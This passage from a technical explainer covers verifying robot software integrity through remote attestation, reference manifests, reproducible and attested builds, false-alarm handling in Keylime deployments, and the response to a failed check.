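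Delays like these could be acceptable for a gripper that opens every few seconds, but not for a joint that needs a command every millisecond. Waiting for the verifier is a larger problem for a moving robot. If a warehouse lost its wireless network, a strict version of TRACES would keep the ordinary software stopped until the connection came back. Caulfield and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with time-critical work, and propose a looser rule under which the program could continue until the timer next ran out, and stop only if the verifier had still not replied. This would give an attacker longer to misuse the robot. The prototype's timer ran for five seconds, long enough for a cart moving at 2 metres per second to cover another 10 metres.

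### Proving that a task ran properly

Sometimes the verifier only needs to know whether one result is genuine, such as a reading of how hard a gripper is squeezing. A proof of execution shows that a specific function produced the result. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe an early design, APEX, in which the circuits set a one-bit flag if the function ran from beginning to end and nothing tampered with its code, data or output. The report includes this flag, which software cannot change.

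APEX does not produce the proof if anything interrupts the function. That is a serious restriction on a robot, where one small processor may read a force sensor and control a motor at the same time. A real-time operating system switches between such tasks so that each meets its deadline, but any switch away from the function would prevent APEX from producing the proof.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes PEARTS, a system that allows interruptions but checks for interference. PEARTS runs the function in a protected region of TrustZone. The operating system schedules a stand-in task, and PEARTS applies the same scheduling decisions to the real one. It checks that the function's code and data stay unchanged during a pause, and that the function resumes at the right instruction.

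PEARTS must also show the verifier where each pause happened and how long it lasted, because a delay alone can spoil a result. If a function asks to wait 10 seconds for a sensor to settle, resuming after two seconds could produce a wrong reading even if nobody had touched its memory. The prototype ran on the same type of microcontroller as TRACES, using an unmodified version of FreeRTOS, a common real-time operating system. Joia Neto and colleagues describe the overhead as modest, but they did not test PEARTS on a complete robot.

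### A model of every legitimate path

Checking stored software requires one reference value for each permitted version of a file, while checking execution requires knowing every legitimate path through the program. Even without loops, a program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions can have $2^{20}$ paths, or just over a million, and one with 40 can have more than a trillion.

C-FLAT's verifier compares the final hash with a list of hashes computed in advance. Abera, Asokan and colleagues say that efficiently exploring every path through a general program is an open problem. For their prototype, they collected legitimate hashes by running the program with a set of inputs. If an unusual but harmless situation later led the program along a path whose hash was not on the list, the verifier would raise a false alarm.

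OAT and DIAT avoid the list by following or counting the arrows in the graph, but they still need an accurate graph. This is difficult to build when the program works out the destinations of some jumps while it runs. If the analysis cannot determine the possible destinations, the engineers may have to allow too many, and the verifier will then accept some jumps that an attacker could misuse. If they allow too few, the verifier will reject some normal behaviour.

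The problem grows with the size of the software. A Pixhawk's 13 modules together took just over a million recorded steps while it produced one new GPS position. A humanoid's main computer runs Linux, ROS 2 and many other programs, several of them at once. OAT's prototype handles only programs that do one thing at a time, and TRACES is designed for single-core microcontrollers without an operating system. None of these experiments shows that the methods would work on a full ROS 2 robot.

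For now, a manufacturer would do better to apply schemes like OAT and C-FLAT to a few small, important operations, such as changing a speed limit or releasing a gripper. The manufacturer is also best placed to do this, because OAT needs the source code and each new release may need a new control-flow graph. C-FLAT can add its instructions to a finished program without the source code, but this changes the program's hash, so the baseline has to contain the hash of the modified version.

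### Intact software and false sensor data

A robot can run the right program along a legitimate execution path and still act on false information. A counterfeit satellite signal could make a GPS receiver report the wrong place, and the navigation program would then process that position correctly. DIAT explicitly assumes that sensor readings are correct. OAT's comparison would also miss the false position, because it detects only changes made after the program has stored a reading.

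A robot can also send false data. In a 2026 experiment on a physical Franka robotic arm, *Seeing is Not Believing* showed that reported sensor data could differ from what the arm did, even when the official ROS 2 program files were unmodified and the messages were authenticated. Comparing those files with their factory hashes would not have detected the mismatch. The experiment assumed that whoever was checking the arm had no independent sensor, such as a ceiling camera, watching it.

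## Where does the baseline come from, and what if the factory's version is bad?

The baseline normally comes from the manufacturer, which hashes the software it has just built and gives the verifier a signed list of the hashes. An auditor who has no such list can take hashes from a robot believed to be clean. Neither method shows that the factory's software was good. If an intruder altered it before the manufacturer computed the hashes, or the manufacturer itself added something harmful, every affected robot will pass the check.

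### The manufacturer's signed list

A build turns the source code that programmers write into the files that a robot runs. The manufacturer can hash each file as soon as the build finishes. An auditor who relies on those hashes assumes that nobody tampered with the build computers, that nobody has stolen the key the manufacturer uses to sign the list of hashes, and that the list covers every component that matters.

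Engineers call a signed list of reference values a reference integrity manifest. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024) sets out what the manifest should contain. The signed part identifies the product, its version and the manifest's creator. It also contains either the reference values or the hashes of other files that hold them, so one signature protects everything.

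A robot maker may buy its laser scanner from one company and its battery controller from another. Under the Trusted Computing Group's scheme, the robot maker can include each supplier's manifest in its own, keep the supplier's signature intact, and sign the whole collection. A verifier can then confirm that the scanner company vouches for the scanner's firmware and that the robot maker chose that firmware for this model.

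Companies that change the product later can add manifests. According to NSA's *TCG PC Client RIM*, the original manufacturer, system integrators and resellers may all take measurements. A reseller who installs an operating system would issue a supplementary manifest, and each new patch gets another. Each of these refers to an earlier manifest, so the verifier can follow the machine's history.

Some hardware makers already supply such lists. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes manifests in the Trusted Computing Group's format for the drivers and start-up firmware of its Hopper and Blackwell processors. The format was slower to reach small controllers, but NSA's *TCG Component RIM* envisages manifests for devices that use DICE and have no TPM, which could include the controllers in a robot's joints.

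### CoRIM

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compact format called CoRIM for the IETF. Unlike RFC 9334, CoRIM is meant to become a standard, but draft 11, published on 6 July 2026, was still a work in progress.

CoRIM separates values that apply to a class of devices from values that apply to one device. A robot maker could publish a single firmware hash that covers every joint controller of a given type, and a separate calibration value for the left knee of robot 7. If a robot has twelve identical controllers, index numbers distinguish them. The format also accepts ranges for settings such as safety limits.

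The verifier records who made each claim. Suppose a robot reports the hash of its scanner firmware. If the hash matches a value that the scanner company signed, the verifier records that the company supports the claim. If it matches no signed value, the robot is the only source for the claim. The operator's policy can require support from a particular company for each component. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that the values for a component come only from the party that knows it best.

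A manifest can contain a mistake, such as a missing hash. CoRIM gives the manifest a version number separate from the software's, so its creator can correct the manifest without implying that the software has changed.

### Twenty values instead of 1,024

Manufacturers list values for each component because the number of combinations grows very quickly. Suppose a robot has a bootloader, a kernel, motor firmware, ROS 2 and a motion program, and the manufacturer supports four versions of each. A single hash for the whole robot would need a reference value for every combination:

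$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}024 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 20$$

Adding a fifth version of the motor firmware would add one value to the list of 20, but 256 to the list of 1,024.

The shorter list accepts all 1,024 combinations, including ones that nobody has tested. If the manufacturer has approved only a few, it can list those as well. Carmakers have a more precise method in Uptane, an update system that Asokan and colleagues describe. Every control unit in a car signs a statement of its software, and the car's main unit sends these statements to the manufacturer with the vehicle's identification number. The manufacturer then chooses the right software for each unit and signs instructions tied to that unit's serial number. A robot maker could keep the same kind of record for each robot. Asokan and colleagues point out that Uptane does not verify that a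 unit installed its update properly, so an auditor would still need attestation.

### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the programs and libraries that make up a product, with their suppliers and versions. Its main use is finding known flaws. If researchers discover a flaw in one version of an encryption library, the operator can look up which robots contain that version.

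Such a list may be useless for detecting tampering. In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out minimum contents for these lists, which included each component's name and version but not its hash. The altered OpenSSL library in the ROS 2 experiment could have kept its original name and version number, and so matched a list without hashes. A list with hashes can be part of a baseline, provided the hashes are of the files installed on the robot and not the packages they came in.

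The list also has to be complete, and people have to agree on what counts as a component. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) argues for this shared understanding. One company might list ROS 2 as a single item, while another might list every package in it.

Robots make this harder because their software comes from many places. *Seeing is Not Believing* surveyed 5,322 ROS-related code repositories and found that they belonged to 3,636 owners and that only 76 were marked as official. It also examined 4,429 Docker images, which are ready-to-run software packages. Images from outside the main publishers accounted for 7.6 million of 74.7 million downloads, or about 10%. A robot maker may therefore depend on hundreds of strangers, few of whom are likely to publish signed reference values, though these figures don't show that any of the software is malicious. The same problem extends to the pretrained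 models, drivers and firmware that *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists among robots' outside dependencies.

### A unit assumed to be clean

An auditor without a manifest can take a robot believed to be untouched, copy its storage using other equipment, hash every file and use the hashes as reference values. The Trusted Computing Group allows owners to create their own manifests, so the auditor can sign this list and use it like the manufacturer's.

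An auditor does better to start with two robots of the same model, hardware revision and release. Files that differ probably contain serial numbers, keys, logs or calibration data, and the auditor can set them aside for separate checks. The matching files become the baseline. This method assumes that at least one robot is clean. Tampering with only the other would then show up as a difference, though the auditor might mistake it for a legitimate one.

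Buying the two robots from different sellers makes the assumption safer. If one robot in 100 has been altered, each independently of the others, the chance that both are altered is one in 10,000. But this calculation fails if the tampering happened at the factory, or if one robot infected the next, which Makris and Finisterre warned could happen through UniPwn. Buying a hundred robots would not reveal a factory-wide change, because all of them would match.

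An owner can also record hashes on the day of delivery. This method needs no second robot, and the hashes include that unit's own calibration. It can reveal only changes made after delivery, so any tampering in the warehouse or on the lorry becomes part of the baseline.

Whoever creates the baseline also has to protect it. According to Asokan and colleagues, many small controllers used to check their firmware against a checksum stored in the same rewritable memory, where an attacker could replace both. Newer controllers store the reference hash in fuses that the manufacturer can set only once. An operator's verifier needs similar protection, because an intruder who can add an altered program's hash to the verifier's approved list doesn't have to hide the program.

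### Who can carry out the audit

The manufacturer can audit a robot far more easily than anyone else can.

| Auditor | What the auditor can use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Source code, build records, decryption keys and the hash of every release | It may not want to find or report its own faults |
| Owner | The robot, and hashes recorded at delivery | No source code or keys, and perhaps no published hashes |
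| Regulator | Whatever the law allows it to demand | It still depends on the manufacturer for a complete and honest record |
| Independent laboratory | Several units from different sellers, and specialists who can analyse programs without source code | Encrypted storage, locked chips and deliberately obscured programs |

Outside researchers ran into these obstacles on Unitree's robots. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1's configuration files were encrypted with fixed keys, so they could be decrypted without a running robot. If Unitree had managed its keys properly, the G1 would have been safer from intruders but harder for him to audit. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe having to decipher programs that Unitree had disguised by translating them into instructions for an invented processor.

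Work like this can show what a program does, but it does not give the auditor the hash of the official release. Suppose a laboratory analyses a motor controller and finds a function that disables the speed limit. Without reference values from the manufacturer, the laboratory may be unable to tell whether an intruder or the factory added the function.

A manufacturer could remove much of this difficulty by publishing its hashes. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason not to, because nobody can recover a program from a 32-byte hash. Published hashes would let an owner check a robot without asking the manufacturer's permission each time. They would not be enough for encrypted storage, where the owner also needs a key or some way to make the robot report the correct hashes of its decrypted files.

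### When the factory's version is already compromised

In 2020, intruders used the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, to reach its customers. Their program replaced a source file while the company's computers were compiling a product called Orion, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the compiled software and distributed it as an ordinary update, which up to 18,000 customers installed.

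The victims ran servers, not robots, but the attack would affect a comparison of robot software in the same way. SolarWinds would have computed any hash of the finished product with the malicious code already in it, so a customer's copy would have matched. That copy also had a genuine signature. A programmer reading the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong, because the attackers' code was added only during the build.

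Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a deeper version of the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Someone reading the compiler's source code could still find the alteration. So the attacker adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations again. Once this version has been compiled, the attacker can delete every trace from the source. Anyone who then uses the altered compiler to recompile the clean source gets another altered compiler.

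Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted tools. A robot's owner could therefore read every line of the source code and still not know what the motor firmware does. The owner would also need to know which compiler the factory used and where that compiler came from.

CVE-2026-1442 is a different kind of weakness, because the factory's version may be sound but a robot could accept someone else's version in its place. INCIBE classes it as the use of a hard-coded cryptographic key. According to NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, an attacker can get the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates and could use it to alter an update that a robot would still trust. The weakness appeared to affect every product that Unitree offered on 26 February 2026.

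According to the NIST record, when it was published there was no publicly documented way to get an altered package onto a robot through the update process without the owner's knowledge. The flaw therefore shows that the robot's own check is weak, but not that anyone has distributed altered firmware.

A comparison could catch such a package if the reference values reached the auditor by a separate, trustworthy route. If the auditor instead downloaded an update from an unofficial site and hashed it, the altered version would become the baseline. A digital signature avoids the underlying mistake because the robot needs only the public key, which can't be used to sign a package.

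Signing keys can also be stolen. According to Asokan and colleagues, The Update Framework (TUF), on which Uptane is based, can require signatures from several keys, with the most important ones stored offline. One stolen key is then not enough to approve a false release. These protections would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the company itself approved the malicious release.

### Rebuilding the software independently

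A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce identical bytes. Other people can then repeat the build on their own computers and compare its hash with the manufacturer's. If Orion's build had been reproducible and its source open to outsiders, an independent rebuild would have produced a clean file whose hash differed from that of the file SolarWinds distributed.

Many builds are not reproducible. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, explain that compilers often record the build time or file locations, and that tasks running in parallel may finish in a different order. Programmers can remove these harmless differences, though it takes work. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that packages in Nix, a system for building and installing software, can be rebuilt identically on a large scale. This is good evidence that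 reproducible builds are achievable for open-source software on ordinary computers, but weaker evidence for motor firmware built with a chipmaker's own tools.

Somebody also has to rebuild the software. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing until independent verifiers compare the results and installation tools act on them, and says that no known package manager or app store acted on such results at the time. *Lila* (2026) presents a tool for comparing results that spreads the monitoring of Nix rebuilds among many participants. If a robot's source code is secret, the manufacturer would have to give a laboratory confidential access to it.

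A matching rebuild proves that the program came from the stated source code and tools. It won't reveal Thompson's compiler if everyone rebuilds with the same altered copy, because their programs will all match. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes a partial answer called bootstrapping. Programmers start from a binary much smaller than a compiler, or ideally from code that a person can read, and use it to build a trustworthy set of tools step by step.

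### Public logs of released firmware

A manufacturer could send one customer a special version of the software, signed with the usual key. Other customers would never see it, and the targeted customer would have no reason to suspect it. A public log makes this harder. The manufacturer enters the hash of every release in a list that anyone can read and nobody can rewrite without being noticed, and robots refuse any release that is missing from the list.

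Researchers have built such systems for Linux packages. In *Contour*, Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017) tested theirs on the software repository of Debian, a version of Linux. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposed a log that also ties each installed program to source code people can inspect. The paper reported numerous anomalies in two years of real updates, including missing source code. In its design, separate logs record one another's contents, so an operator who showed different lists to different people would risk discovery.

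*Decentralized Firmware Integrity Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Ethereum Blockchain* (2026) describes a prototype that publishes a firmware hash on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Devices compare their own firmware with this hash, which removes the need to trust one company's hash server. The check still depends on each device measuring its own firmware accurately, and the ledger preserves a hash of malicious firmware as reliably as any other.

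A log therefore proves that a release is public, and can show when it appeared. SolarWinds would have logged its malicious update, because the company believed the update was genuine. Investigators could later have used the entry to identify which copies to remove.

### Attested builds

Kettle applies attestation to the build itself. The build runs on a server inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the server's administrators cannot read or change that area's memory through software. Arko and Asad's account of Kettle is a supplier's, since they work for Confidential.ai, the company that develops it.

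Kettle first hashes the source code, the outside libraries and the compiler, and combines these hashes into one. It then runs the build, hashes the finished files and writes everything into a provenance document, a record of what went in and what came out. The processor signs a report that contains:

$$\text{report data} = \big(\mathrm{SHA256}(\text{provenance document}),\ \text{random number}\big)$$

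An auditor checks the processor's signature and confirms that a genuine version of Kettle was running. The auditor then hashes the provenance document and compares the result with the signed report, then hashes the finished file and compares that result with the hash in the document. Nobody has to repeat the build, so it doesn't matter if a second build would produce slightly different bytes. The auditor also needs a reference value to recognise a genuine Kettle, and its developers made Kettle's own build reproducible so that outsiders can compute that value themselves.

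This could suit robot makers who want to keep their source code secret. Kettle can receive the code over an encrypted connection, so the server's owner never sees it. A laboratory could inspect one version of the motion program in confidence, and the robot's owner could then check that the firmware came from exactly that version without seeing the code.

The proof depends on AMD or Intel, whose processors sign the reports. Arko and Asad exclude physical attacks on the server and acknowledge that researchers have found flaws in such environments. They say that Kettle proves "identity, not intent". If the source code or a library contains a backdoor, Kettle will still build it and record where it came from.

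The next table applies the three remedies to the cases above. The answers are inferences from how each remedy works.

| Problem | Independent rebuild | Public log | Attested build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders add code during the build, as at SolarWinds | Detected if the rebuilders' tools are clean | Not detected | Detected if they act from outside the protected environment |
| The compiler is altered, as Thompson described | Not detected if everyone uses the same compiler | Not detected | Not detected, but the record identifies the compiler |
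| Somebody alters a package after release, as CVE-2026-1442 might allow | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The manufacturer sends one customer a special version | Detected if the customer's copy is compared with a rebuild from the public source | Detected if the version is missing from the log | Detected only if the customer checks which source it came from |
| The official source code contains a backdoor | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

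The last row would include the Go1's remote-access service if it was in Unitree's own source code. Unitree could have rebuilt that software identically, logged it publicly and attested the build, and the service would still have opened a tunnel whenever the robot started. To find it, somebody has to read the code or watch what the robot does, and even a careful reader can miss a fault that its author tried to hide. The three remedies make that work more useful, because an inspector who has examined one version of the source can confirm that the robots in the warehouse are running it.

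## Why do unmodified robots fail the check?

Unmodified robots fail the check when their software or settings change for an innocent reason and nobody has updated the baseline to match. Worn-out storage and faults in the checking software can also cause false alarms. Nearly all the evidence comes from servers, where updates are the best-documented cause. Robots receive updates too, and technicians also replace their motors and recalibrate their cameras.

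### Innocent causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Example on a robot | What would support an innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The update arrives before the baseline | The robot installs new motion software at night, and the verifier gets the new hashes in the morning | The manufacturer's signed list contains the new hash |
| An update fails halfway | The battery runs out when six of twelve joint controllers have new firmware | Every hash belongs to either the old release or the new one |
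| A technician replaces a part | A spare knee motor comes with last year's firmware | The repair record names the part, and the hash belongs to an official release |
| Calibration or site settings change | A technician recalibrates a camera, or the operator lowers the speed limit | The service record contains the new values |
| The owner installs software | A university laboratory adds its own navigation program | The laboratory has the program's hash on file |
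| Programs write logs and caches | The robot saves an error report or a map of the aisles | The file contains only data of the expected kind |
| Storage fails | One bit flips in worn flash memory | Two readings of the same file give different hashes |

*rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), a study of software for controlling mobile-phone networks, also names outdated reference values as a cause of mismatches.

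A robot with new firmware on only some of its joints may pass the check if the baseline accepts both the old and new releases and has no rule against mixing them. Such a rule makes more untampered robots fail, but the operator may still want it because a robot whose joints run different releases might not walk properly.

A single harmless file is enough to make a machine fail the check. *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, part of Keylime's manual, suggests testing an installation with a script that only prints "hello world". In the sample output, 781 entries match the baseline and one does not, so the machine fails. Keylime then stops requesting reports from it, so a real intrusion could go unnoticed until somebody deals with the false alarm.

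The checking software can also be at fault. GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws, lists a flaw in version 7.12.0 of Keylime, one such program. After an upgrade to that version, the server that registers machines could not read records written by older versions, which caused the reporting program on the machines to fail. A bug report at Red Hat, the Linux company, describes a test machine that failed the check after running two scripts signed with different keys. It passed when only one of them ran, and the problem disappeared with a different version of the reporting program. Since both scripts were signed, the fault was most likely in the checking software.

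### The Keylime case study

In *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025), Ruffin and five colleagues studied false alarms experimentally in a case study of Keylime used with Linux's IMA. According to a summary of the results in *PRA-TLS* by Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), unexpected operating-system updates made machines fail attestation although nobody had attacked them. The study also identified five weaknesses that could let an attacker avoid detection. Sasaki and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so their summary is evidence that updates cause false alarms, but not of how often.

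The remedy in the case study was to generate the list of permitted files dynamically. Sasaki and colleagues say this mitigates the problems but still relies on continuous online monitoring. Such monitoring could work for a warehouse robot with good Wi-Fi, but not for a farm robot that spends the day out of range.

Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, described related difficulties to Linux developers in February 2025, after experimenting with Keylime in a simulated deployment. Malicious software could go unnoticed among files the policy ignores. Scripts were hard to cover because the kernel cannot easily tell them from text files that contain only data. Measuring every file a program reads might solve this, but Wang suspected it would make the machine unbearably slow.

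An operator who ignores more files to stop false alarms therefore also gives an intruder more places to hide.

### Signed hashes in updates

Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, explain why it is difficult on Linux to prevent false alarms by sending the verifier a complete list of new hashes before an update. Software packages contain program files and scripts that change the machine's settings during installation, and the final settings can depend on the installation order. For example, if two packages each create a user account, the account numbers may depend on which package was installed first, so two machines with identical programs could have different account files. Security updates also arrive at unpredictable times, which makes it harder to send the list first.

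In 2015, Berger and colleagues proposed attaching a digital signature to each file's hash and including the signatures in the machine's report. The verifier would then need one certificate to check them, and could accept a new file whose hash it had not seen before. But every Linux distribution would have had to change how it makes packages, and the signatures would not have covered changes that installation scripts made to settings.

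Ozga and colleagues tried to solve both problems by placing a server between the machine and the usual sources of software. The server downloads packages from several mirrors, which are public copies of the distribution's collection, and uses the version that a majority of them provide. With $2f+1$ mirrors, it can tolerate $f$ dishonest ones. The server rewrites the installation scripts so that they always produce the same changes. It then signs the files and passes the package to the machine, whose later reports include the signatures.

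The method supported 99.76% of the packages in the main collections of Alpine Linux, a compact version of Linux. It made the collections 3.6% larger, and finding a majority among mirrors on three continents took at most 2.2 seconds. If the unsupported packages were spread evenly, a robot with 500 packages would have about one unsupported package. The experiment did not involve robots, and a robot maker would have to add its own motion software and motor firmware to the system.

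Ozga and colleagues also assume that the distribution builds its packages honestly. If intruders altered a package during the build, as they did at SolarWinds, the server would still sign it. They protect the server's signing key by keeping it in SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. Using SGX made the rewriting take about 1.18 times as long.

Some distributions have since begun signing individual files, as Berger and colleagues proposed. According to Keylime's manual, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.3 includes file signatures in its packages. Some packages lacked them until recently, so the manual says owners need to update everything and, if the machine was set up without signatures, reinstall every package. The same method was still a work in progress on two related distributions, CentOS and Fedora.

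Updates remain a problem in practice. In *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge*, Sturmann and Peters (2025) still listed methods for handling updates among the requirements for feasible remote attestation. They added that large numbers of devices and poor network connections create further difficulties outside data centres.

### Two altered robots among 10,000

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 robots every day, an intruder has altered two of them, and the check catches both. If each of the other 9,998 robots has a probability $p$ of failing, then the share of failed robots that somebody has altered is about:

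$$\frac{2}{2 + 9{,}998\,p}$$

The last column assumes that a technician spends half an hour on each failed robot.

| False-alarm rate per robot per day | False alarms | Real detections | Share of failures that are real | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 1 in 6 | 6 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 1 in 51 | 51 hours |

To achieve the rate in the first row, an unmodified robot could fail only once in about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

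These figures are for the day the check catches the two altered robots. If technicians repair both and nobody alters another, every alarm on the following day is false. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator would investigate about 300 false alarms over 30 days to find two altered robots.

The false alarm rate is hard to keep low because a robot fails the check if even one of its files differs from the baseline. Suppose the baseline covers 3,000 files, and each has a one in a million chance per day of changing for an innocent reason. About 0.3% of robots would then fail every day, which is 30 robots in a fleet of 10,000.

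False alarms may also arrive in batches. If an update reaches 500 robots before the baseline includes it, all 500 fail at once, and one altered robot is easy to overlook among them. Sorting the failures by component and hash makes it easier to find. If 500 robots have the same unknown hash for the motion program and one has a hash that no other robot has, the auditor should examine that one first. The auditor still needs the manufacturer to confirm that the shared hash belongs to the new release, since an infection of the kind Makris and Finisterre warned about could also produce 500 identical hashes.

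Staff who have investigated a hundred failures and found no intruder may start approving failures without investigating them. An operator can avoid this by making the check more tolerant, but each kind of tolerance leaves something unchecked.

### Accepting any signed file

If the verifier accepts every file with a valid signature from the manufacturer, an update no longer causes a false alarm just because its hashes are new. However, according to Keylime, signatures, unlike hashes, do not protect against someone renaming files or replacing them with other signed versions. The verifier could therefore accept an outdated release, or a signed factory test program in place of the robot's normal motion program.

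The verifier can reduce the danger by also requiring a particular file name and a minimum version number, provided the signature covers both. The manufacturer then has to raise the minimum whenever it fixes a serious flaw, and robots that have not yet installed the fix will fail the check.

Signatures can also cause false alarms. Keylime's manual mentions files signed with the wrong type of hash, files signed with a key that the verifier does not have, and files that changed after signing. If a robot maker started using a new signing key without first adding it to its customers' verifiers, every updated robot could fail the check at once.

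### Read-only system images

A manufacturer can put the operating system and the robot's standard programs into one read-only image. An update replaces the entire image, so the manufacturer adds only one new hash to the baseline. If the robot has room for two images, it can write the new one beside the old one and switch over only when the new one is complete. If the battery dies during the update, the old software is still intact.

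This takes up storage space and makes it hard for owners to add programs or make small repairs. It also does not cover joint controllers that store their firmware separately.

A robot with a read-only system image still needs writable storage. On Kairos, an operating system built around such images, Keylime's own program needs a folder that survives restarts for its keys and certificates. A robot would also need space for maps, calibration values and network settings. The hash of the read-only image does not cover any of this data, so an intruder could change the data that the robot's programs use without altering the image.

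### Separating fixed files from variable ones

An auditor can avoid false alarms from logs and caches by not measuring them, but somebody first has to decide which files to leave out. Planas Dominguez, in *Update to version 0.2.7+1*, went through the file types in openSUSE, a version of Linux, to identify which parts of the system change, including logs and temporary files.

The example policy in Keylime's manual tells IMA to skip logs, temporary files and several kinds of file system, including one that containers (ready-to-run bundles of software) commonly use. The policy's comment on containers reads "we almost always want to ignore them". This may be reasonable on a server whose owner checks the containers in another way. But if a robot's navigation program runs in a container, the same policy could leave that program unmeasured while the rest of the system passes.

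A stricter rule would skip files only if the robot never runs them as programs. The operating system can enforce part of this by refusing to start programs from the folders for logs and maps. That does not protect the data, however. If somebody removed a forbidden zone from the robot's saved map, the robot might drive into that zone even though all its programs were unchanged.

Another method has the robot update the check values for files that change often. openSUSE's *SDB:Ima evm* describes keyed hashes that the kernel recalculates whenever such a file changes during normal operation. The key stays on the TPM, and nobody can use it while the machine is off. The method would detect an edit to a settings file if somebody took out the robot's disk to make it. It would probably not detect an edit by an intruder with root access to the running robot, because the kernel would recalculate the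 hash after that change too.

### Ranges for settings

Range checks prevent false alarms when operators adjust settings for their own sites. But a harmful change can stay within the permitted range, as with the industrial arm's calibration, and two settings that are each within range can be dangerous together.

Suppose a warehouse cart may have a speed limit $v$ between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and may start braking when an obstacle is at a distance $d$ of between 0.5 and 2 metres. The cart slows down at a rate $a$ of 1 metre per second squared. Ignoring its reaction time, it can stop before reaching the obstacle only if:

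$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.5 metres per second, the cart needs about 1.13 metres to stop. An intruder could set the highest speed and the shortest braking distance, and both values would pass their range checks, but the cart would hit the obstacle. Adding the formula to the baseline would catch this combination, but the auditor would have to write such a rule for every group of settings that affect one another, and would need to know how the robot brakes when loaded.

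Recording the exact approved settings for each robot would close this gap, but every forgotten entry would cause a false alarm.

### Update records for each robot

The server that distributes updates can notify the verifier of each robot's scheduled updates. Suppose robot 7 is due to receive new motor firmware between 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. During that hour the verifier accepts the old hash or the new one, and afterwards it accepts only the new one. Technicians can also notify the verifier when they replace a part or recalibrate a camera.

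With this method, the verifier does not have to accept every supported release on every robot, and it can detect an update that never arrived. Continuing the checks during the update and accepting only two hashes is safer than suspending the checks for that hour.

The records of updates and repairs need accurate times and serial numbers. A robot that was out of range for a 2 a.m. update will fail a 3 a.m. check, and a technician who enters a repair to robot 7 under robot 8 may cause false alarms on both. The records also need the same protection from intruders as the baseline. Requiring a second person to confirm unusual entries would help but slow down urgent repairs.

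### What to do after a failed check

The operator should first repeat the check with a new random number, without restarting the robot. A second check may pass if the first failed because of a storage error or an outdated baseline. The operator should keep both reports even if the robot passes the second time, because an intruder might have restored the original file between the checks.

On a robot that uses IMA, the second check may fail even if somebody has corrected the file, because the old entry stays on IMA's list until the robot restarts. According to Keylime's manual, if the list contains an invalid signature, the operator should reboot the machine to start with a clean list. An operator who suspects an intruder should save any evidence held in memory before rebooting.

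If the second check also fails and no update or repair explains it, the operator should stop the robot and isolate it from the network. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports that Keylime detected a forbidden program or file on a server in under one second and then revoked the server's network key. After about three seconds in total, the other servers no longer accepted its connections.

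Revoking a robot's key would not stop its motors. A robot also needs a way to stop safely, because a humanoid may fall if it suddenly loses power and an arm may drop what it is holding. The operator should leave one connection to the verifier open, or attach a cable, so that the isolated robot can still send evidence.

Isolating every failed robot may be impractical after a bad update. If 500 robots fail with the same hash, the operator can ask the manufacturer about that hash and immediately isolate any robot that fails differently. Whether the 500 should keep working in the meantime depends on what they do. An operator might let a small floor-cleaning robot continue, but should stop a robot that lifts heavy loads near people.

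The evidence to save includes the failed reports, the event log, the baseline the verifier used, and the robot's recent update and repair records. An operator with the right equipment should also copy the working memory while the robot is still on. After the robot is off, a technician can copy its storage using a trusted computer.

Operators can also use old reports to test a corrected baseline. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a system that stores past reports so that auditors can replay them, including for "what if" checks. After the bad update, for example, an operator could add the missing hash and replay that morning's 501 failures. If 500 now pass and one still fails, the operator knows which robot to investigate without checking the entire fleet again.

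Finally, the operator can restore the software. Ozga and colleagues note that operators may restart or reinstall machines that fail attestation. Restarting will not remove a malicious file from a robot's storage. The technician should install a fresh copy from a source outside the robot, because an implant like the one Makris warned about could interfere with the robot's own updater.

Reinstalling the main computer's software does not replace the firmware in the joints, scanner or battery, so the technician has to restore that firmware separately or replace the parts. Calibration values should come from the last trusted service record or a new calibration, because a backup taken from the suspect robot could restore the intruder's changes. The operator should also replace any passwords and keys the intruder might have copied.

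The robot then needs another check and a supervised test drive before it returns to work. If the intruder got in through a flaw in the factory's release, reinstalling that release restores the flaw, so the robot should stay off the network until the operator has a fix or has blocked that way in.

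## Does the comparison work when the robot's behaviour is learned?

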